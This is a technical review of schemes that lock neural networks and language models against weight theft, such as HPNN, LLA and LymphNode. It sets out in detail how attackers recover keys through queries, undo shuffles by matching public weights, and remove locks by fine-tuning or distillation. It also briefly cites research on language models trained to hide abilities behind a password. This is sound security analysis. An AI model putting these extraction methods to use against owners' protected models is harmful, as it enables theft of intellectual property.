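In a deep network, the input at which a neuron switches depends on the key bits in earlier layers, but not on its own bit or any later one. The attack therefore starts at the first hidden layer and recovers all of its bits before moving to the next. At each switching point, it treats the layers before the neuron as a single linear calculation, which is accurate as long as the step is too small to switch another neuron.

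The test fails when the attacker cannot change one neuron's sum without changing others. If two inputs feed three neurons, for example, keeping two of the sums constant usually fixes both inputs, and therefore the third sum. The same problem arises wherever a layer is wider than the input or than some earlier layer. Inactive neurons make it worse because they pass nothing on, and in a newly initialised network about half the neurons in a layer are inactive for any given input.

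Li and colleagues use training to guess these harder bits. They replace each unknown sign flip with a multiplier between −1 and 1, collect the working copy's outputs for random inputs, and adjust only the multipliers until the file gives similar outputs. For example, a multiplier of −0.5 on neuron 1 gives an output of 0.5 for (2, 1). The working copy gives 2, so training moves the multiplier towards −1. After training, a negative multiplier means a key bit of 1 and a positive one means 0. Multipliers further from zero give more confident guesses.

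One wrong bit can ruin the attack on every later layer, so the attacker checks the guesses before going on. The attacker puts the guessed bits into the file and uses it to predict where the neurons of the next layer should switch, then queries the working copy at several points around each predicted location. If the bits are right, a neuron switches there and the copy's output bends. If a bit is wrong, the prediction almost certainly misses, and the outputs lie on a flat surface. When most of the predicted bends are missing, the attacker flips the bits guessed with the least confidence, first one at a time and then in larger combinations, and repeats the check. After the last hidden layer, the attacker instead compares the file's outputs with the copy's.

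Li and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends with a correct key, assuming that the check never accepts a wrong one. They support this assumption with an informal argument about the number of input dimensions. The proof allows up to 2^n rounds of correction in a layer with n key bits, so it doesn't show that the attack is fast. The evidence that the attack is practical comes from the experiments.

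### Every bit recovered

The experiments used a single graphics card and the same four networks whose wrong-key accuracy Li and colleagues had measured. The setup divided the key bits equally among the chosen hidden layers and locked neurons at random within each layer. The trained guess was also run alone for comparison. Random guessing would get about half the bits right.

| Network | Key bits | Recovered by the trained guess alone | Recovered by the full attack | Queries in the full attack | Time in seconds |
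|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 32 | 100% | 100% | 156 | 0.18 |
| Two hidden layers | 128 | 87.6% | 100% | 444 | 0.35 |
| LeNet | 128 | 85.9% | 100% | 1,464 | 10 |
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 58.6% | 100% | 28,096 | 347 |
| ResNet-18 | 196 | 56.6% | 100% | 122,744 | 1,247 |
| Vision transformer | 128 | 54.7% | 100% | 18,912 | 1,445 |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 54.6% | 100% | 95,808 | 6,705 |

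The full attack also recovered every bit in the five cases the table leaves out. For the smallest network, it used exactly three queries per key bit plus 60 more. This network narrows from 784 inputs to 256 neurons and then to 64, so the nudging test determines every bit. Its lock is also the clearest example of one that looked strong in accuracy tests but was easy to break. A wrong 128-bit key ruined the network's accuracy, but the attack found the right key in about a third of a second.

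The lock barely protected the large networks. For the 196-bit ResNet-18, the trained guess got barely more key bits right than random guessing would, yet accuracy was only 0.1 points lower than with the right key. Someone who only wanted a working classifier did not need the attack, though an exact copy is more useful for computing adversarial examples against the original.

Wrong keys did far more damage in the tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, but Li and colleagues did not attack a large network locked heavily enough to fail without its key, so it is uncertain how the work of recovering a key would grow for such a network. Going from 128 to 196 bits multiplied the number of queries by more than four for ResNet-18 and by five for the vision transformer, where checking and correcting guesses took most of the time. With thousands of bits, that stage could become very slow, but the bits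 that the nudging test can determine would still take little work to recover.

An owner might try to stop the attack by returning only the class. In the small network, −2 and −1.4 both mean class B, so nudging the input at (2, 2) would reveal nothing. Hiding the scores makes the attack harder, but growing evidence suggests that it is not enough. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reconstructed networks with four and six hidden layers from class labels alone, without any file, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random inputs. Those networks had only 16 neurons per layer, and the method still needs a great many queries. Defences built specifically against extraction have also had trouble. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) attacks one that its designers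 had presented as the first of its kind.

An attacker can recover some keys without a working copy. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) describes an attack on a lock that swaps columns of a binarised network's weights according to a key generated in the chip. The attacker tries both values of one key bit at a time, measures accuracy over many classifications, and keeps the value that gives slightly higher accuracy. The work grows in proportion to the key's length, and recovering the key and the weights took a couple of minutes. The attack targets only column swaps, so it does not show whether the schemes by Rajendran and colleagues that combine swaps with sign flips are secure.

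### LLA's reply

All four researchers behind the attack on HPNN also helped design *LLA*, a lock for large language models that appeared in December 2025. It is meant to avoid the features that made HPNN easy to attack. It shuffles values at one place in one block of the model instead of flipping signs across many layers.

The shuffle takes place in a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. The module multiplies the token's values X by a table W_up, which produces a longer list, applies an activation function σ, and multiplies by a second table, W_down, to return to the original length:

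Y = σ(X W_up) W_down

LLA inserts three matrices and their reverses:

Y = σ(X W_up P) R K (Kᵀ Rᵀ Pᵀ W_down)

P, R and K are all orthogonal, so multiplying any of them by its transpose (marked ᵀ) cancels it out. P moves the most influential values to the front of the list, R mixes them, and K shuffles the mixed values in groups of 16. The owner stores W_up P as one table and everything in the second pair of brackets as another. The file contains the effect of Kᵀ but not K itself. The locked chip supplies K at each inference.

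P is needed because shuffling neurons at random hardly affects a language model. LLA finds the neurons behind the model's few unusually large values by tracing those values back from the module's output. A neuron scores highly if its activations are large and W_down gives it a strong influence on those large outputs.

Moving these neurons to the front is not enough, because an attacker could find the few that matter most, try every order for them and ignore the rest. R prevents this by spreading each large value over many positions. Suppose four activations are (8, 0, 0, 0). A mixing matrix of the type LLA uses can turn them into (4, −4, −4, 4). If a wrong key swaps the first two, the list becomes (−4, 4, −4, 4), and undoing the mixing gives (0, 0, −8, 0). The swap has moved the large value to another neuron and reversed its sign. In the designers' tests without R, some random keys still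 gave fairly good results because they happened to keep most of the critical neurons in place.

K shuffles values instead of flipping signs because flips are easier to recover by training. The designers tested a version that kept the same mixing but used sign flips as the key, and the attack recovered up to 100% of the key bits of a Llama model with about four billion parameters. An attacker can train a sign flip as a multiplier that moves gradually from −1 to 1, but training a shuffle requires representing every possible destination of every value.

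LLA's position in the network is also meant to block the nudging test. In one of the test models, the module expands 3,072 values to 9,216, so an attacker generally cannot change one of the 9,216 alone. All the key bits are in this one layer, so there is no sequence of locked layers to solve one by one. The designers' argument that the 2024 attack would therefore fail is plausible, but they did not run the attack to test it.

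### What two hours of searching can show

The robustness tests covered four language models with about four to eight billion parameters. The attacker could query an authorised copy and see its scores for every possible next token. One attack used training to search for the shuffle, and the other used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and combined candidate keys. The training attack did better throughout. Each run was limited to two hours on one graphics card, and the designers reported the best of three attempts.

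The attacker returned at most 86% of the protected neurons to their original positions when there were 256 of them, and at most 38% when there were 8,192. This is good evidence that protecting more neurons makes these searches harder within this budget.

It is weaker evidence that the key is safe. A random shuffle of 16 values leaves one of them in place on average, so guessing would score about 6%. A search that reaches 38% has recovered a good deal of information about the key, and one that reaches 86% has on average only about two wrong positions left in each group of 16. In Li and colleagues' attack on HPNN, training recovered 57% of the 196 key bits for ResNet-18, and checking and correction recovered the rest. The reported tests of LLA include no comparable correction after training, although an attacker can always compare the file's outputs with the authorised copy's.

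The time limit is also tight. The attack on the 196-bit vision transformer took 6,705 seconds, so it would have barely finished within a two-hour limit. Someone who wants a model that cost millions to train can use more computing time than two hours on one card. Anthropic spent about 60 hours and $100,000 finding its attack on HAWK, the proposed signature scheme, which had survived two years of expert review.

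*LLA* nevertheless says that model locking offers "guaranteed security". No theorem in the paper limits what an attacker can learn about K, and a failed key search shows only that the particular search failed. The paper's other claim, that the lock can withstand a range of known key searches, is much closer to the evidence. The designers also acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power might train a replacement for the whole locked block. In their December 2026 statement on cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". LLA is a year old, and its own designers made most of the published attempts to break it.

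### Attacks on related locks in 2026

Several schemes for protecting language models on customers' devices resemble LLA, and some of them were broken in 2026. These schemes keep a secret shuffle or similar transformation in a trusted execution environment and do the heavy multiplication on an ordinary graphics chip. The attacker owns the machine and can record everything that passes between the two.

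*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on the type of lock used in TransLinkGuard. In this type of lock, protected hardware adds random noise to the activations before shuffling them, so that an observer cannot match the values before and after. Fresh noise would hide the shuffle, but to remove its effect afterwards, the protected hardware would have to repeat the multiplication that the graphics chip was supposed to take over. Practical versions therefore prepare a few noise vectors in advance and combine them in new proportions each time. Every combination lies in the small space that those vectors span, so an attacker who watches many runs can work out this space and then the shuffle. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes.

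Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found a weakness that many such schemes share. They showed that the weight changes in seven published designs are special cases of one formula:

(W + S + L) D Π

S changes a few scattered weights, L adds a mask with a simple repeating structure, D rescales the columns of the table, and Π shuffles them. None of these steps hides a column's direction much. For example, rescaling (3, 4) to (6, 8) doesn't change its direction. If the owner fine-tuned a public model, each column still points in nearly the same direction as its public counterpart, so an attacker can match the columns to the public ones and undo the shuffle.

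In three runs against a language model protected by all four steps, the attack recovered every column's position. Over ten combinations of model and task, fine-tuning the recovered weights on at most 1% of the task data gave an average accuracy of about 90%, whichever scheme had protected them, compared with 91.1% for an attacker with the unprotected weights and 62.5% for one with only the public model and the same data. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier designers for declaring their schemes secure after a few obvious attacks had failed. They also propose a stronger scheme that mixes columns together, which reduced the attack's average accuracy to 62.2%, but they tested it only against the existing attack and do not claim that it is secure in general.

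Neither team attacked LLA, and the schemes they broke lack its mixing step. That step may add less protection than it seems to, because the chip has to multiply by R at every inference, so R is stored as a readable part of the model. If the locked model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, an attacker could find P by matching the columns of the first stored table with the public model's, apply the same P and R to the public W_down, and compare the rows of the result with those in the file. The attacker could then read K from the order of the rows, without querying the model. Keeping R secret would not necessarily prevent this, since *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) describes how to estimate a hidden rotation by aligning disguised weights with public ones.

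An attacker who owns the machine might not need a related public model either. The attacker can read the blocks before the lock and calculate the values that enter the shuffle. If the locked block's output passes through ordinary memory, the attacker also knows the result, and K is the only unknown in a set of linear equations. About as many tokens as there are protected neurons should be enough to solve them. The published tests of LLA include neither calculation.

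The number of possible shuffles gives no protection against any of these methods. LLA needs 896 key bits for 256 neurons. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) notes that designers of two other schemes had cited the number of possible shuffles as a barrier to attack. It then attacks one of them, KV-Cloak, which protects the stored context of a user's conversation, not the weights.

### Why queries do not expose a cipher key

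A gated network's output depends on the input, the stored weights and the key. Someone who has the file knows the input and the weights, so each output from an authorised copy gives them information about the key. LLA makes this information harder to use but doesn't remove it.

When a model's weights are stored in an encrypted file, its output depends only on the input and the decrypted weights. If an owner encrypts the same model under two different AES keys, the two authorised copies give the same output for every input. An attacker therefore cannot use queries to learn which key belongs to which file, or to test one bit of the key by looking for a bend in the output.

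Queries can still reveal something about the weights, and in the worst case an attacker might reconstruct all of them. The attacker would not have the AES key, however, because knowing what an encrypted file contains does not help to find its key. If the owner encrypts later releases under the same key, the attacker still cannot open them. By contrast, an attacker who recovers a gate key can unlock every update that the owner locks with it.

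## Attacks that remove the lock without the key

An attacker who cannot find a gate's key may still make the model work without it. Yan tested three ways of doing this on a small digit classifier with a reject class. The attacker had the weights but did not know the secret vectors or the gate's type, strength or position.

### Fifty labelled digits

The first attack loaded the file and ran the network without any gating code. The network rejected 99.2% of the test images and classified 0.9% correctly. In a separate test with a key of zero, it rejected only 81.7%. The two results should match, because a zero key leaves every activation unchanged. Accuracy with the right key also differed slightly between the tests, so Yan may have used two separately trained copies. Training taught the network to reject images when the key was wrong but not when it was missing, and the rejection rate without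 a key may vary between training runs.

The second attack replaced the output layer. The new layer had ten outputs instead of eleven and started with the old layer's weights for the ten digits, so in effect the attacker deleted the reject output. The attacker then fine-tuned the network for ten passes through a few labelled images. The third attack kept only the first convolutional layer and trained a new classifier on its output. Yan also trained new networks from scratch on the same number of images:

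| Labelled images | Fine-tuned, last layer only | Fine-tuned, all layers | New classifier on first layer (better of two types) | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 58.8% | 64.8% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| 500 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 88.5% | 88.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 92.1% | 93.4% |
| 5,000 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.2% | 96.9% |

Training the locked network on 50 labelled images, about five of each digit, brought it to within about one percentage point of its accuracy with the correct key. A new network trained on 5,000 images was still less accurate than the retrained one, so having the locked file helped the attacker more than having 100 times as much labelled data.

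Retraining every layer worked no better than retraining only the last one, so the earlier layers did not need retraining. The gate in this network multiplies each activation by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. If valid keys are as likely to be positive as negative, those factors average 1, and without the gate the later layers receive activations from the middle of the range they were trained on. Most of the recovery may not have needed labels, but Yan does not report the accuracy after the reject output was removed and before fine-tuning began.

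The third attack did worse than training from scratch at every size. Yan concludes that the key had contaminated the features in the first layer. That may be so, but the first layer of a digit classifier detects little more than edges and strokes, and the attacker had discarded the second convolutional layer, which combines them. Cutting an ungated network at the same place would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the key. In either case, the useful knowledge is in the later layers, which the second attack kept.

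Yan recommends changing the secret vectors regularly because anyone who learns them can open the gate. This helps a service whose owner can replace the running model, but the old vectors will still work on a stolen copy.

### Comparing the attack with a fresh start

Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and designers who tested other locks on harder images have mostly reported more resistance to attack. Few of them measured how well an attacker could do with the same data but without the locked file, which is the comparison the matching game requires.

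Chakraborty and colleagues claim that HPNN withstands fine-tuning. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the evidence, an attacker who starts from a random wrong key uses more computing power than one who trains a new network. But an attacker with only a few labelled images cannot train a good network from scratch, however much computing power they have, so the locked file could be valuable to them even if repairing it were slow.

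AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*, tested how the position of a gate affects fine-tuning. Their gate divides the activations at one point in a ResNet-18 into small blocks and shuffles the values in each block in an order set by the key. With the right key, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 95% wherever the gate was placed. *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022) describes a lock that instead scrambles the stored weights with a key generated in the chip. The table compares their results with three others.

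| Lock | Attacker's data | After fine-tuning | Rough figure for a fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's gate | 50 MNIST images | 97.9% | 64.8% |
| Shuffling gate after the first layer | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 69.4% | 54% |
| Shuffling gate near the output | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 94.6% | 54% |
| *LymphNode* | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 52.5% | over 79% |
| *Device-Bind*, all layers scrambled | 6,000 MNIST images | 96.0% | 97% |
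| *Deep-Lock* | 6,000 MNIST images | about 10% | 97% |

Only the first fresh-start figure comes from the same experiment as the attack. The CIFAR-10 figures come from Antti Tarvainen and Harri Valpola, who trained a different network on 1,000 and 4,000 labelled images in 2017. The 97% is Yan's result with 5,000 digits. The figures from other experiments are good enough to show large differences but not small ones.

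As AprilPyone and Kiya conclude, the gate after the first layer was the most robust of those they tested, but the attacker's 69.4% accuracy is still well above what 1,000 images would probably give without the file. The gate near the output hardly protected the model, because the layers before it are intact and the attacker only has to relearn what comes after. Although this gate has by far the most possible keys, a simple search that swapped two entries of the key at a time, and kept the swaps that did not reduce accuracy, found a key that gave 89.3%.

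AprilPyone and Kiya retrained the whole network, but an attacker who knew where the early gate's shuffle was might also be able to undo it more directly. The shuffle acts on blocks of 256 values, so the attacker could insert a layer with 65,536 weights (256 × 256) that mixes the values in each block, and train only that layer.

The 96.0% figure for *Device-Bind* probably doesn't mean the lock failed. A new network trained on 6,000 digits would do about as well, so the scrambled file seems to have given the attacker no help. With the same lock, a simpler network without convolutional layers reached 88.1% on MNIST, and the two networks reached 80.1% and 59.2% on Fashion-MNIST. Telling whether the file contributed to those three results would require training the same networks from scratch on the same images.

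*Deep-Lock* reports that its networks stayed at the level of guessing, about 10%, after fine-tuning, whereas it gives accuracies of 82.43% and 78.53% for HPNN under the same attack. But an attacker with 6,000 labelled digits could discard the scrambled weights, train from small random ones and get about 97%. Scrambling the bits of a weight can turn 0.05 into a number with dozens of digits, and training rarely recovers from such a start. The test therefore shows that the locked weights are a bad place to begin training, which suggests that fine-tuning gains nothing from the file. It provides little evidence about an attack that uses the weak key schedule.

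*LymphNode*, the scheme that adds a fixed disturbance to some channels, had a similar result. Pei and colleagues gave the attacker the model's parameters and a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, and after 50 passes accuracy had recovered only to 52.46%. Three other ways of locking a model ended between about 53% and 55%, and they take the similarity as a sign that *LymphNode* is as resistant as much heavier defences. A likelier explanation is that the training procedure was weak, because accuracy stopped at nearly the same level for four very different locks, and a new network trained on fewer images does much better. An attacker who tuned the learning rate or started again would probably have passed 52% easily.

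*A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) considers an attacker with a different aim, who retrains a locked model to accept a new key and could then sell it under their own lock. The scheme shuffles or alters the input images instead of the activations. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after retraining ranged from 12.69% with 100 images to 86.31% with 10,000, though training a new model from scratch on 10,000 images would probably give similar accuracy.

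### Locks that leave most weights alone

Scrambled weights are easier to repair when only part of the network is scrambled. In *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection*, fine-tuning restored less accuracy when more layers were scrambled. Scrambling only the first convolutional layer gave the least protection, presumably because that layer is small and its edge detectors are easy to relearn. SCCH (2024), an Austrian software research centre, calls fine-tuning a major threat to partially encrypted networks.

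The AdaLoc experiments, in which an owner's own fine-tuning undid earlier locks, support the same conclusion. If the altered weights of a sparse lock can be told apart from the rest, an attacker needs to retrain only those.

Designers do report resistance for some sparse locks. *EdgePro*, which needs only five locked neurons in VGG-19, claims robustness against fine-tuning and pruning. *Access Control of Semantic Segmentation Models Using Encrypted Feature Maps* (2022) applies a key to activations in networks that label every pixel of an image. Fine-tuning on 5% or 10% of the training data left these networks less accurate than they were with the key, and the paper concludes that the attacker could not use them to full capacity. That is a low standard for a lock, because a thief may be content with a slightly worse model, and recovering most of the accuracy with a tenth of the data would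 spare the thief from collecting the rest.

### Deleting the gate from the software

An attacker can remove some locks without retraining the model, because these locks are separate instructions in the program that runs it. Khan's gate for language models is a hook, a function that the software calls just before the output layer. Anyone who can edit the program can delete the call. Khan assumes that nobody can do so, and notes that an attacker with access to the files could also steal the adapter, the small set of extra weights that fine-tuning added to the public model.

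If an attacker deleted the hook, the one remaining obstacle would be the behavior that the adapter trained into the weights, which is to reply with a block message when the prompt lacks a key phrase. Earlier work suggests that a little more training could remove this behavior. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to answer like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability in full, and sometimes also restored abilities hidden behind other passwords. An attacker who only wanted the underlying public model could avoid the lock by leaving out the adapter.

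Yan's gates for language models are also hooks, but deleting them is not enough to unlock the model. The network was trained to depend on the key, and without it the classifiers rejected every input. KeyObf similarly produced invalid output when its designers bypassed the credential check. In both cases the attacker still has to repair the model, whereas Khan's transform has no counterpart in the stored weights, so removing it leaves nothing to repair.

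*LymphNode*'s disturbance has no counterpart there either, so an attacker who can edit the software only has to skip the step that adds it. Pei and colleagues suggest disguising the code or having the hardware check it. They also argue that pruning cannot remove the lock, because the disturbance sits in the channels the network most needs and pruning usually removes the ones it needs least. This is a reasonable argument about pruning, but an attacker who can prune channels can also subtract a constant from them.

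Forging the credential is harder than removing the disturbance, at least for an attacker who treats the credential as a pattern in the image. Pei and colleagues gave an attacker 500 images, each with and without the credential. One attack averaged the differences between the two versions and added the result to new images. The other trained a neural network to turn ordinary images into authorised ones. Neither attack ever produced a valid credential for this lock. Both succeeded every time against a simple lock that opens when a small visible patch is in the image, and the neural network succeeded 23.8% of the time against a lock that uses a faint fixed pattern.

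Averaging does not defeat the credential because the changes that set its 32 bits depend on the image, and a forged image fails if even one bit is wrong. The second attack failed because a network trained to make the pixels nearly right leaves small errors, which are enough to flip a bit in the sixth binary place.

### Relearning one block of a language model

*LLA* does not estimate how much computing power an attacker would need to replace its locked block by distillation, a weakness its designers concede. The lock's structure suggests the amount could be modest.

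The matrices that lock the block change only the rows of the second stored table that belong to protected neurons. In the smallest test model, which has four billion weights, each row contains 3,072 of them. Protecting 256 neurons changes about 786,000 weights, or roughly 0.02% of the model. Protecting 8,192 neurons changes about 25 million, or under 1%.

An attacker could leave out the secret shuffle, hold every other weight fixed, and train the shuffled rows until the model's outputs match those of an authorised copy. A perfect solution exists, because putting the rows back in their original order would restore the original model. The attacker does not have to find that order, since any values that make the outputs match will work. Training can adjust these values gradually, which it cannot do with a shuffle.

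*LLA* argues that training with a wrong key can take more computation than training from scratch, but gives no measurements. This is hard to believe because the attack targets so few weights, while training a language model from scratch requires processing an enormous amount of text. The test models are evidence that this kind of repair works. They belong to the Minitron family, which Nvidia made by removing parts of larger language models and using distillation to restore their performance.

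Deleting the locked block would probably not work, even though *LLA* cites a finding that a 13-billion-parameter language model lost little performance when researchers removed a quarter of its layers. The designers lock the block where the model's few unusually large values first appear, and the model depends heavily on those values.

Nobody appears to have published this attack on LLA, so how much effort it would take is unknown. In the closest result for language models, Zhou and colleagues successfully attacked related locks. They also measured what an attacker could do with the same data and only the public model, which makes their result easier to interpret than most of the tests on image networks.

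### Imitating a model whose weights are encrypted

All of these repairs start from readable weights. Fine-tuning calculates how the error changes as each weight changes, which is useful only if the network already does something sensible. Reading the bytes of an encrypted file as weights produces meaningless values, which are a worse starting point than the small random weights anyone can generate.

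Distillation avoids the file altogether. Pei and colleagues measured how well it works on a ResNet-18 with no defence, which got 92.54% of CIFAR-10 images right, and on the same network behind *LymphNode*:

| Queries | Imitation of the undefended model | Imitation through *LymphNode*, without a credential |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.88% | 13.71% |
| 5,000 | 56.25% | 14.76% |
| 10,000 | 66.16% | 14.68% |
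| 50,000 | 85.24% | 15.28% |

Encrypting the stored weights would not change the middle column, where 50,000 queries brought the imitation within about seven points of the original.

*LymphNode* did far better in this test. It also beat two defences that alter a model's answers, which held the imitation to 45–49% at 50,000 queries. But the attacker had no credential and was learning from a model that was right only 16.47% of the time. A service that refuses unauthorised requests gives such an attacker even less to learn from. A paying customer receives unaltered answers and could presumably train an imitation about as good as the one in the middle column. Against such customers, Khan recommends query limits, watermarks and terms of use.

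A query limit protects a model better when its file is encrypted than when it is gated. Suppose the owner of a digit classifier allows 50 queries. An outsider without a usable file can train a new network using the answers as labels. With 50 correct labels, that network would reach about 65% accuracy in Yan's setting, or perhaps somewhat more if the service also returns probabilities. Someone with the gated file can use the same 50 answers to repair it and reach about 98%.

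## Measured costs in speed, training and hardware

Designers of gates and sparse weight locks often leave a model readable because they expect encryption to slow it down too much. Xue and colleagues call the overhead of encrypting every parameter "unacceptable", and Pei and colleagues call the overhead of cryptographic methods "prohibitive". Neither statement includes a timing. Some forms of encryption are very slow, but the simplest adds a few seconds when the model starts and no delay afterwards. By contrast, some gates make every answer take 60% to 70% longer.

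The slowdown from either method depends largely on how often the computer does the extra work. A program can decrypt the weights once, when it loads the model, or each time it uses them. An activation gate adds arithmetic for each input. The model's owner may also have to retrain it, supply special hardware or accept lower accuracy for authorised users.

### Decrypting once

A language model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, fills a 16 GB file. Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, put the average speed of an advanced hardware AES engine at about 8 GB per second. One engine therefore decrypts the file in

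16 GB ÷ 8 GB per second = 2 seconds

The surveyed engines ranged from 1.5 to 19 GB per second, so decrypting the model takes 11 seconds at the slowest speed and less than one second at the fastest. The user waits once, at start-up, and the model then runs at its normal speed.

The networks that Xue and colleagues wanted to avoid fully encrypting were much smaller. They altered at most 48 weights in each network, and never less than 0.000205% of its weights, so the largest network had at most about 23 million weights. At four bytes per weight, the same engine would decrypt a network of that size in about 12 milliseconds.

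Software can be far slower than a dedicated engine. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, unoptimised code for ResNet18 took 0.3 seconds with plain AES, 1.3 seconds with the added step that spreads the weights evenly, and 2.7 seconds with weight shuffling. The paper attributes the gap between the last two times to AES code being better optimised than shuffling code. Both of those times include running the model to check an attacker's guess, so an authorised user may wait less.

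The time should grow in proportion to the number of weights. The eight-billion-weight model has about 700 times as many weights as ResNet18, so this code would take about three and a half minutes to run plain AES on it. That is roughly 100 times as long as the hardware engine takes with the same cipher and file.

### Decrypting at every use

*Deep-Lock* decrypts all the weights again for every query so that the unlocked model does not stay in memory between queries. The paper reports timings from a 56-core Intel Xeon server, using software that processed the weights one after another. It describes the slowdown as insignificant for the two smaller networks and higher for the CIFAR-10 network, which has 1.25 million parameters. It gives the times only in a chart, so any figure for the slowdown is an estimate.

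Most of this overhead comes from repeatedly decrypting the weights. Software could avoid the repetition by decrypting them once at loading, but the decrypted weights would then stay in memory. It could also decrypt them once per batch of 100 images, which would reduce the overhead per image.

Repeated decryption is a bigger problem for language models, because an ordinary one reads nearly all its weights to produce each token. A single engine that decrypts 8 GB per second would add two seconds per token for the 16 GB model through decryption alone. A graphics memory bus carrying 336 GB per second, the top speed Zuo and colleagues list for one common type, delivers the same weights in about 0.05 seconds.

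In 2020, Zuo and colleagues simulated a graphics chip that kept weights encrypted until they reached it, so that an attacker who tapped the wires between the chip and its memory could not read them. The chip's six AES engines could process a combined 48 GB per second, while graphics memory buses generally carried more than 160. Encrypting all the traffic reduced the number of instructions the chip completed per clock cycle by 45% to 54% during matrix multiplication. Ordinary processors lose only about 5% with a similar method, because their memory is slower and an AES engine can roughly keep up with it. Adding engines to a graphics chip takes a lot of area and power, since each one occupies more than a square millimetre and can use over a watt.

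Their design, SEAL, leaves the least important weights and their activations unencrypted. It also stores each encryption counter beside its data, which avoids separate memory accesses. On VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, SEAL reduced instructions per cycle by only 5% to 7%. But the cipher's guarantee no longer covers the whole model. Zuo and colleagues used attack experiments to decide how many weights they could safely leave readable, so for those weights SEAL's security rests on experimental evidence, as a sparse lock's does.

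In *GuardNN*, Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) built a prototype accelerator that encrypted everything, using an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. Across four image networks, it was 0.2% to 3.1% slower than the same accelerator without encryption. Most of the slowdown came from the limited speed of the three AES engines, and adding a fourth reduced the maximum to 1.9%.

*GuardNN* saves time because a neural network reads and writes memory in a predictable order, so the chip can compute the encryption counters instead of fetching them. The prototype also needed much less memory traffic than a large graphics chip, since its fastest run handled only about 350 images a second. Its 3% loss is therefore compatible with the loss of about 50% that Zuo and colleagues simulated for full encryption, because memory encryption slows a chip substantially only when the AES engines cannot keep up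 with the memory.

### Confidential computing on current GPUs

Confidential computing extends a trusted execution environment to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models. In July 2026 NVIDIA published measurements for its Blackwell GPUs, reporting up to 98% of the performance of the same system with confidential computing turned off. The test ran Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters, on an HGX B300 server with an Intel processor.

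NVIDIA tested 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The number of tokens per second fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, or 3.9% on average. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, the loss never exceeded 3.6%. The largest loss came with shorter prompts and 128 simultaneous requests.

NVIDIA attributes the slowdown to GPU commands taking longer to start, which matters most when the commands are small, and to encrypted data moving more slowly between the main processor and the GPU. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it does not delay individual answers. NVIDIA lists the delay before the first token among its measurements but leaves it out of the table of results.

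Researchers outside NVIDIA have found similar losses, but only with well-configured software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on a single machine with B200 GPUs. The loss was about 1% to 3% with a correctly configured system, and 30% to 40% with standard inference software as supplied. Protection had no effect on the GPU's computing speed, energy use or usable memory. The losses arose when the main processor communicated with the GPU and when GPUs exchanged encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in the results.

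*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested an older GPU with two sizes of language model. Confidential mode reduced throughput by a fairly stable amount, but the larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. An operator may therefore need spare capacity at busy times even if the average loss is small.

These are server GPUs. An owner who ships a model to phones cannot expect the same figures there.

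### The cost of never decrypting

Homomorphic encryption is slow. Cerium, a system that spreads homomorphic computation over several GPUs, took 134 seconds for an encrypted run of Llama-3-8B, according to its late-2025 paper. A modern GPU processes a short prompt with the unencrypted model in well under a tenth of a second, which is more than a thousand times faster.

Adding GPUs does not always increase speed. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that Cerium's way of dividing the work was slower on eight RTX 5090 GPUs than on four in every test, because the links between the GPUs carried only 63 GB per second. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues ran all 32 layers of the model on a 128-token input using a single NVIDIA H100.

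Such systems usually protect the customer's input from a server that has the readable weights. A model owner who wants to hide the weights from the customer's machine would have to encrypt them too, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one.

Storage would also become a problem. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under homomorphic encryption, packs 32,768 values into one encrypted block. A block consists of two lists of 65,536 numbers, and each number can have up to 1,763 bits:

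2 × 65,536 × 1,763 bits ≈ 29 MB

The same values take up about 0.066 MB as ordinary two-byte weights. At the full block size, a 16 GB model would grow about 440-fold, to roughly 7 TB. A practical design could use smaller blocks for the weights, but it would still need far more memory than ordinary encryption, which barely changes a file's size.

### Extra work in gates

A gate may add almost no arithmetic and still slow a network noticeably, as the disturbance in *LymphNode* does. On a laptop with an RTX 4060 GPU, it raised the time to process one image from 1.70 to 2.74 milliseconds (61%) for ResNet-18 and from 1.54 to 2.60 milliseconds (69%) for ViT-Tiny. In batches of 128 images, ResNet-18 processed 14.8% fewer images per second and ViT-Tiny processed 6.7% fewer.

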